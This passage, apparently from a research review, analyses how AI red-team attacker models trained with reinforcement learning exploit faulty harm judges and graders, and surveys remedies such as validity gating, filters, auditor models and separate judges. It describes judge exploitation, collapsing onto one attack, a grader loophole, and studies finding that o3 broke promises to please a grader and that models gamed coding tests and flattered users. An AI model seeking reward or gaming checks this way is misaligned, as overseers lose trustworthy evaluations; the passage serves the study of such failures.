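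Belaire and colleagues' reward has no such criterion, so it doesn't compare the target's answer with the goal. An answer that is harmful in a way unrelated to the goal earns full reward, and it would also count towards the reported success rate, which requires only a "toxic" response. Their planner may still pursue the goal it is given, because it starts from a model that follows instructions. The paper doesn't report how many of the successes matched their goals.

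### Collecting credit for alarming words

An attacker could also learn to elicit answers that sound dangerous but contain nothing useful. Yan and colleagues found that many judges flag such answers as harmful. Nobody has yet shown an attacker learning to exploit this weakness during training.

If a judge's rules cover any attempt to comply with a harmful request, flagging an empty threat is correct, but the reward is badly designed for measuring danger. If the rules require usable content, the flag is the judge's error.

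Rewards based on the attacker's own message, like the message-only reward in *Red-Bandit*, are the most exposed, since threatening vocabulary alone could raise them.

### The penalty on the attacker's own message

Belaire and colleagues subtract the harm score of the attacker's message from the reward to favour subtle attacks. In their ablation, rewarding only the answer's harm did not make attacks less detectable, so the penalty appears to help make them harder to detect.

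The penalty also reduces the reward for harmful content that the attacker supplies itself. If the message and the answer both score 0.95, the difference is zero. But the same guard scores both texts, and the reward can't distinguish a harmless message from one whose harm the guard misses. With invented scores:

| What happens | Harm score of answer | Harm score of message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
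| An openly harmful request works | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Small talk | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| An innocent question gets a harmful answer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| A disguised harmful request works | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| The target repeats harmful content that the guard missed in the message | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| An innocent question gets a harmless answer that the guard wrongly flags | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

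The cases in the bottom four rows earn the same reward, but only the first is the subtle attack that the penalty is meant to encourage. The attacker will learn whichever is easiest to produce, which depends on the guard's blind spots.

This isn't always a flaw. If the guard also filters messages to the real product, a message that gets past it exposes a real weakness that the developer needs to find. If the guard only stands in for human judgment, the attacker may just be learning the guard's quirks.

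The top row shows a different problem. A target that answers an openly harmful request has failed badly, but the attacker earns no more for finding this than for small talk. An attacker trained with this penalty would tend to miss the most basic failures, so its results are weak evidence of how a target handles blunt requests.

Belaire and colleagues trained attackers with four different guards and measured success within five turns against Llama-3.1-8B:

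| Guard used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 75.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.1% |
| Llama Guard 2, 8B | 69.4% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 62.2% |

They conclude that stronger guards tend to train better attackers. That may be right, but success rates don't show whether an attacker learned to write subtle messages or only to avoid one guard. To find out, someone would have to score the attacker's messages with guards it wasn't trained with. If it had learned to be subtle in general, all of those guards should rate its messages as harmless.

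### What token-level credit changes

With one score per message, Belaire and colleagues' guard would give two verdicts, one on the message and one on the answer. For masking, they report using five tokens, which gives 5 single masks and 10 pairs. The guard scores the message and the answer again for each of these 15 masks, adding 30 verdicts, any of which can be wrong.

Masking also creates a way to earn credit that doesn't exist with a single score. Because a token's credit depends on how the message scores without it, the attacker can gain by making the *masked* message look worse. Suppose a message contains the sentence "I would never hurt anyone", and the guard assigns these scores:

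| Text | Harm score of message |
|---|---|
| Whole message | 0.05 |
| Without "never" | 0.60 |
| Without "hurt" | 0.03 |
| Without both | 0.03 |

Because the formula subtracts the message's harm, hiding "never" alone gives that word a credit of 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. Hiding both words gives each a credit of 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02. If no other masks hide "never", its average credit is about 0.27, while "hurt" gets −0.02. The attacker could learn to add reassuring sentences whether or not they affect the target. A reward for the whole message would not encourage this, because a message that already scores 0.05 gains nothing from the extra sentence. This follows from the formula, but nobody has checked whether it happens in training.

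Masking has a mixed effect on the other routes. It gives negative credit to words that make the attacker's message look harmful, which discourages the attacker from supplying harmful content or using alarming vocabulary itself. It does little about alarming words in the target's answer, because the formula hides only the attacker's words. It also can't correct for harm unrelated to the goal, because if the reward doesn't depend on the goal, neither do the token credits it is divided into. If the guard wrongly flags a harmless answer, masking may assign the credit to the words in the attacker's message that caused the error.

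Token credits give an auditor a record of which words earned reward. If "never" earned high credit in thousands of messages, the auditor has a specific suspicion to test, which a single score of 0.9 wouldn't provide. Recording the three parts of the credit separately would be especially useful. If most of the credit came from making the message look harmless or following the guide, the attacker could be increasing its reward without getting more harmful answers. The record wouldn't show which words changed the target's behaviour, though.

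### Repeating one success

Attackers often settle on a few attacks that work. Perez and colleagues' most aggressive attacker did this, as did Beutel and colleagues' attacker when they trained it on the classifier alone. This route has more evidence from real training runs than any other.

The judge need not make any mistakes for this to happen. The attacker earns the same reward for its thousandth copy of an attack as for the original, although the copy tells the developer nothing new. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible attacker writes each message $x$ with probability

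$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model's probability and $R$ the reward. Take two messages that were equally likely at the start, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.7. If $\beta = 0.1$, the better one becomes $e^2$, or about 7, times as likely as the other. If $\beta = 0.01$, it becomes $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely. An attacker with a weak penalty should therefore almost never use the 0.7 message, even though it may reveal a completely different weakness.

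One remedy is a novelty bonus. Zheng and colleagues compared two kinds. The whole-message version turns each message into an embedding and gives a higher bonus to messages that are less similar to past ones. The token-level version gives a bonus after each token:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{\rho(s_{t+1})\,d(s_{t+1})}$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the message so far, $\rho$ measures how common similar beginnings are among all past attacks, and $d$ measures how common they are among the current attacker's attacks. If $\rho = 0.5$ and $d = 0.4$, the bonus is 5. For a rarer beginning with $\rho = 0.1$ and $d = 0.2$, the bonus is 50.

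The two versions performed about equally well. This directly tests a token-level reward in red teaming, though the reward is for novelty, not harm. The test is also very small, with GPT-2 as both attacker and target and messages of at most ten tokens. The token-level version might have a greater advantage in longer messages.

Novelty bonuses don't depend on the judge, so its mistakes can't distort them directly. But they reward a new way of fooling the judge as much as a new attack, and they reward nonsense even more. Some of the methods that Zheng and colleagues tested therefore limit how much gibberish the attacker may write, using another classifier that the attacker could also learn to fool. Beutel and colleagues found that attackers could make their messages look more varied by adding arbitrary text, so they introduced a length penalty to stop this.

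Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that even methods designed for variety got stuck. The attacks could look varied by the usual measure, the distance between embeddings, and still concentrate on one category of harm, such as privacy. (Belaire and colleagues report a high 0.92 on a measure of this kind without any novelty bonus, but this doesn't rule out such clustering.)

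To fix this, they trained the target after each round to refuse the attacks found so far, then reset the attacker to its starting state. Attacks that had worked earned little reward in the next round, so the attacker had to find others. The attacks became more varied over about five rounds, and the extra steps added only 6% to the training time.

*Active Attacks* compares this with the same attacker-training method against a fixed target. It trained two copies of the target, each to refuse one method's attacks, then tested each copy against the other method. *Active Attacks* succeeded 31.28% of the time, and the fixed-target method succeeded 0.07% of the time. The paper describes this as a more than 400-fold improvement, but the two figures come from different attackers against different targets. They do show that *Active Attacks* found many weaknesses that the fixed-target method missed,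 while the fixed-target method found almost none that *Active Attacks* missed.

This remedy would also remove the reward for many of the judge's false positives, but it would make the target needlessly cautious. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer, the target learns to refuse the harmless question that led to it, and the attacker can no longer earn reward from that question. Yun and colleagues found that the target's scores on six general ability tests barely changed, but those tests don't measure needless refusals. They also used Llama Guard 2 to supply the reward, determine which attacks succeeded and assign the categories for measuring variety, so its errors could affect all three.

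OpenAI trained GPT-Red against several targets that were themselves being trained. In early experiments with only one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding targets with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. Attacks that succeeded against one of nine targets often failed when OpenAI replayed them against the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had not just learned a single trick that worked on every target.

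### Learning what the grader wants

So far, the attacker has needed only trial and error. When an output happens to earn reward, training makes similar outputs more likely. A more capable model might work out what its judge rewards and aim for that directly.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose models seek reward. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the model is seeking reward.

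They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool, then either break its promise or fail:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
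| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on the grader's supposed preferences. Across 14 coding tests, their influence on coding style also grew during training, though the trend was weak or mixed on some tests. Training a model to cheat on its tasks had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

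None of these models was a red-team attacker, and Højmark and colleagues measured whether models follow a grader's preferences but didn't test whether they can find its errors. Some attackers are now well placed to do both. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, a strong reasoning model, and can test many versions of an attack before submitting one. Its testing tool returns the target's response and feedback from judge models. An attacker that had learned to seek its judge's approval could use that feedback to search for the judge's mistakes while developing a single attack, without waiting for training to reinforce exploiting them. The results on cheating also suggest that exploiting one judge's errors might make an attacker more inclined to look for others, but nobody appears to have tested this.

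## How can a harm reward be checked and repaired?

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker model, in July 2026 and calls its training the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI rewarded only the final attack that GPT-Red submitted and gave no credit to individual tokens. GPT-Red therefore couldn't get more reward by writing extra drafts, the way some maths models did by padding their solutions with useless steps.

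### Zero for invalid attacks

GPT-Red trained mainly on prompt injection. A real attacker of this kind might control an email or part of a web page, but not the target's own instructions. OpenAI therefore checks that each attack stays within such limits before scoring it, and an invalid attack earns nothing. In effect, the reward is a product:

$$R = \text{valid} \times \text{score}$$

where "valid" is 1 or 0. Beutel and colleagues' attackers could earn half their reward by satisfying one of two added parts, but no score can make up for a zero in a product.

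Some of the validity checks are ordinary code, which can measure an attack's length or compare its format with what the target expects. Others rely on language models, which the attacker could learn to fool. OpenAI judged the checks highly effective after a qualitative review but gave no error rate.

Code can also check whether an attack succeeded. In one type of task, the developer tells the target never to reveal a PIN, and a program checks whether the target revealed it. This check can't count a threatening tone as a success, as a guard model might.

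Programmatic rewards also have loopholes. One task forbade emojis, symbols and pictograms, but the checking code also counted ordinary Chinese text as a violation, so an attacker could win by getting the target to reply in Chinese. OpenAI says such tricks were common among its attackers, and it collected some of them into a benchmark. A target's score on that benchmark may partly measure how well it satisfies a faulty checker.

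The targets trained at the same time, and OpenAI rewarded them for completing their original task as well as for resisting the attack, so a target that refused everything would have done badly.

### Two filters for harmful answers

GPT-Red also trained on getting targets to produce forbidden content, a task whose reward is closer to the harm rewards in the rest of the field. A program can't easily decide what counts as success on this task, so OpenAI used rubrics that measure how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. It also added two filters against reward hacking.

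One filter rejects messages that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a superficial change, such as a translation. This prevents an attack from earning a reward by getting the model to copy that content. Unlike Belaire and colleagues' penalty, the filter should still let an openly harmful request earn a reward, because a request for dangerous instructions doesn't have to contain them.

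The other filter rejects messages that don't resemble a plausible user conversation. This keeps the attacker from using gibberish that happens to disrupt the target or the grader. But real attackers don't need to sound plausible, so a developer interested in attacks that use strings of meaningless tokens has to test for them separately.

A filter has to be very accurate when real success is rare. Suppose that copying forbidden content into the message earns a reward of 0.95 whenever it gets past the filter, and that the filter misses one such message in 20. Copying then earns 0.95/20 = 0.048 on average. If an honest attack also earns 0.95 when it works, but works only once in 50 attempts, it averages 0.019, so copying still earns two and a half times as much. Honest attacks would earn more only if the filter missed fewer than one copied message in 50.

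The filters are a sensible response to a known fault, but OpenAI reports neither their miss rates nor a comparison with an attacker trained without them. GPT-Red also had less training on this kind of attack than on prompt injection.

### Using the attacks to harden GPT-5.6

An attacker can repeat one trick even when its reward is sound, and GPT-Red's early versions often did this when they trained against a single target. OpenAI also trained attackers against a target that stayed fixed. These attackers did well against that target but worse against others, and they were more likely to settle on a few strategies.

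OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its next production model. It measured how often each attack succeeded over repeated trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests on the stronger half and on other attacks and scenarios held out of training. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections (those in the user's own message) still worked, and that the model's general capabilities were unaffected.

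These results are indirect evidence that the reward mostly tracked real weaknesses. If GPT-Red had mainly exploited its graders, training on its attacks should have done little to protect models against attacks from other sources. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set written by people, but its training included much besides GPT-Red. A smaller controlled experiment is a better test. In that experiment, targets trained against a learning attacker became robust faster than targets trained against fixed attackers, and ended up more robust.

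### Training one model to catch another's exploits

Filters stop only the exploits that a developer has thought of. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to find exploits and another to recognise them.

The method begins with a contest over a reward model that stays fixed. A language model called the Hacker tries to write answers that score highly. A small network called the Auditor looks at the reward model's internal activations for each answer and estimates the probability $A$ that the answer is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is

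$$R + \lambda \log A$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets how much detection costs. With $\lambda = 1$, an answer that the Auditor thinks 90% likely to be genuine loses 0.1, while one that it thinks 10% likely loses 2.3. The Hacker also pays the usual KL penalty.

The Auditor needs examples of both kinds of answer. The genuine ones are answers that people preferred in the reward model's training data. The exploits have to come from the Hacker, but some of its high-scoring answers really are good. Beigi and colleagues pick out the suspicious ones with

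$$S = (1-C)\,G$$

$G$ measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ measures whether, in the reward model's activations, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 3 and the Hacker's answer 5. Then $G = (5-3)/(3-1) = 1$. If $C = 0.9$, the Hacker's answer resembles an unusually good version of the preferred one, and $S$ is 0.1. If $C = 0.2$, it got its high score in some other way, and $S$ is 0.8.

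Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and use it while training an ordinary model, with the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how harshly suspicion reduces the reward. In a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, the reward model could barely tell the groups apart, with average scores of 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, answers with these average scores would earn 0.72 and 0.04.

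The team tested the method on three familiar kinds of reward hacking: agreeing with users when they are wrong (sycophancy), writing needlessly long answers, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | Reward with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
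| Answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding tasks solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers fixed much of the problem, and the Auditor fixed more without reducing the share of coding tasks solved. Test gaming was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

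Beigi and colleagues didn't test the method on an attacker or a harm reward, and an Auditor would probably have to be trained on red-teaming data first. An Auditor trained to detect sycophancy also detected excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77, but AUROCs were only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer to or from test gaming. The method also needs the judge's activations, which are available for open guard models such as Llama Guard. Guard models are trained on labels rather than on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so a developer would have to build the pairs, perhaps from one harmful and one harmless answer to each message.

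Even a perfect Auditor would leave some faults uncorrected. Multiplying a reward by a probability cannot raise it, so an attack whose harm the judge missed would still get no reward. The Auditor could also miss exploits like the translation request, because the judge's verdict is correct there and its activations may look normal.

The experiments also give a reason to catch exploits early. Training a Hacker only to game coding tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. This makes it more plausible that a red-team attacker that exploits one judge would go on to exploit others.

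### Repairing the reward model first

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues at Amazon and Stony Brook University first repair the reward model, then use it to retrain the model it supervises. They argue that the order matters because retraining on a faulty reward would reinforce the behaviour they want to remove.

ARES uses an uncensored language model to write harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. The target answers the request, and a judge scores that answer from 0 (safe) to 5. Separately, the reward model scores the two prewritten answers, which can expose its blind spots even when the target behaves well. Liang and colleagues sort the failures by what needs repair:

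| Target's own answer | Reward model's score for harmful text | What they retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | High | Reward model |
| Harmful | Low | Target |
| Harmful | High | Both |

In the first round, 63.5% of 4,000 samples exposed a failure. After the repairs, 4.3% of samples in a second round did. On HarmBench requests, the share of safe answers rose from 75% to 95%, while needless refusals on a separate test rose from 7% to 10%.

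Repairing the reward model seems to account for a good part of the gain. When Liang and colleagues retrained only the target, using 3,000 successful attack prompts, it gave safe answers to 86% of HarmBench requests. The full method reached 91% with 2,000 samples, so the difference isn't simply due to more data.

Three security researchers checked the judge on 100 answers from the first round. They agreed with all of its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. The judge's scores don't enter the reward during the repairs, which Liang and colleagues say prevents circularity. But the final safety figures also come from the same judging instructions, and the human check covered only answers from before the repairs, so it doesn't show how accurate the judge is on the repaired model's answers.

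ARES doesn't train its attacker, so it doesn't test whether an attacker's reward can be repaired. The judge's scores do change which topics and approaches the attacker tries next, so a consistent mistake could still misdirect the search. The same order of repair could work for a trained attacker. People would relabel answers that the judge had scored wrongly, and the developer would retrain the judge on them before the attacker resumed training. Beigi and colleagues' results suggest that one round of retraining would help but leave exploits for the attacker to find.

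### Checks for token-level credit

None of these methods examines how a reward is split among tokens. Better judges would improve the scores that go into Belaire and colleagues' formula, but the formula would still keep the target's answer fixed when hiding a word. The checks below are proposals based on the known faults of token credit.

A developer could recompute the credits with a second guard that played no part in training. If "never" gets a credit of 0.27 from the training guard and 0.01 from the second guard, the higher credit probably reflects a quirk of the training guard. With five selected tokens, this takes 32 more verdicts per message, as many as the original calculation. Disagreement between the guards is more informative than agreement, because guards often make the same mistakes and both would be scoring the same fixed answer.

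**Masking random tokens** would show how much, if any, of the change in a guard's score comes from leaving a gap in the sentence, whichever word is missing. If hiding a random word typically moves the score by 0.05, a credit of 0.06 means very little. The same data would show whether the tokens that attention selects matter more than others.

A stricter check would be to train a second attacker with each message's credits shuffled among its selected tokens. Shuffling would keep each message's total reward the same, but the credits would no longer match the words. If this attacker did as well as the original, the benefit couldn't come from crediting the right words.

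**People can read the most rewarded tokens.** They could spot reassuring phrases that appear in thousands of messages, or words that the attacker copies from its guide to raise the similarity score. Readers can easily invent a reason why any word mattered, so the list they see should also include random tokens from the same messages, unlabeled. If they find 40% of the highly rewarded words relevant to the attack and 35% of the random ones, the credits are barely better than random selection at finding relevant words. Reading can suggest whether a word mattered, but testing that requires a new answer from the target.

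**Query the target again after masking.** This check deals directly with the fixed-answer problem. With $a$ for the attacker's message, $a \setminus i$ for the message without token $i$, $s$ for the conversation so far and $h$ for the harm score of an answer, the effect of the token is

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \text{target}(\cdot \mid s,\,a)}[h(v)] - \mathbb{E}_{v' \sim \text{target}(\cdot \mid s,\,a \setminus i)}[h(v')]$$

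Each version of the message now gets its own answers, so a word that persuaded the target to comply would have a large effect.

The drawback of querying the target again for each mask is the added running time. Five selected tokens give 15 masks, so each message needs 15 extra answers from the target. Belaire and colleagues report that checking the masks with the guard adds a negligible amount to their running time, because the guard produces only one output per check while the target has to write a whole answer.

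An audit could use a small sample. For 200 messages, one new answer per mask adds up to 3,000 answers, which is enough to show whether the formula's credits broadly match the measured effects. Measuring the effect of a single word reliably takes many more answers, because the target's answers vary at random. If an attack works about half the time, comparing 10 answers with the word to 10 without it gives a standard error of 22 percentage points for the difference. With 100 answers of each kind, the standard error drops to 7 points.

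The target may also react to the gap left by removing a word, so replacing the word with a neutral one would be better where the sentence allows it. If the measured effects then differed from the formula's credits, the developer could generate new answers during training or go back to one score per message.

### A separate judge for the final count

If the same judge is used to train an attacker and to count the attacker's successes, each mistake the attacker has learned to exploit raises the measured success rate. Retesting the attacks with this judge won't reveal the problem, because it will probably repeat its mistakes.

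*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes an attack as explicit judge hacking when it uses the judge's scores to improve itself. Implicit judge hacking doesn't require this feedback, only enough attempts to produce a false positive. Using a separate judge helps against explicit hacking, but any judge that makes mistakes is open to implicit hacking. JailJudge's low AUROC on GCG-REINFORCE is consistent with explicit hacking, but it is a single result for one judge and one target.

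The training judge's count is still useful when compared with a second judge's. Suppose both judges flag 10% of attacks at the start of training, and by the end the training judge flags 80% and the second flags 45%. The widening gap suggests that the attacker has learned something specific to the training judge. It could also mean that the second judge misses real harm in the newer attacks, so people need to read some of the answers.

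People don't have to read many answers to check the judge. If the training judge flags 800 of 1,000 attacks as successful, and people read 100 of the flagged answers at random and find 40 harmful, then about 320 of the 800 are real successes, with a 95% range of roughly 240 to 400. Reading a sample of the 200 unflagged answers would show how much harm the judge missed.

The second judge also must not be used during development. If a developer saves 20 versions of the attacker and keeps the one that this judge scores highest, the selection favours versions that exploit the judge's mistakes, even though its scores were never a training reward.

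Human review matters even when almost every attack fails. When OpenAI ran the set of human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, its grader recorded one success, but a human reviewer found that the grader was wrong.
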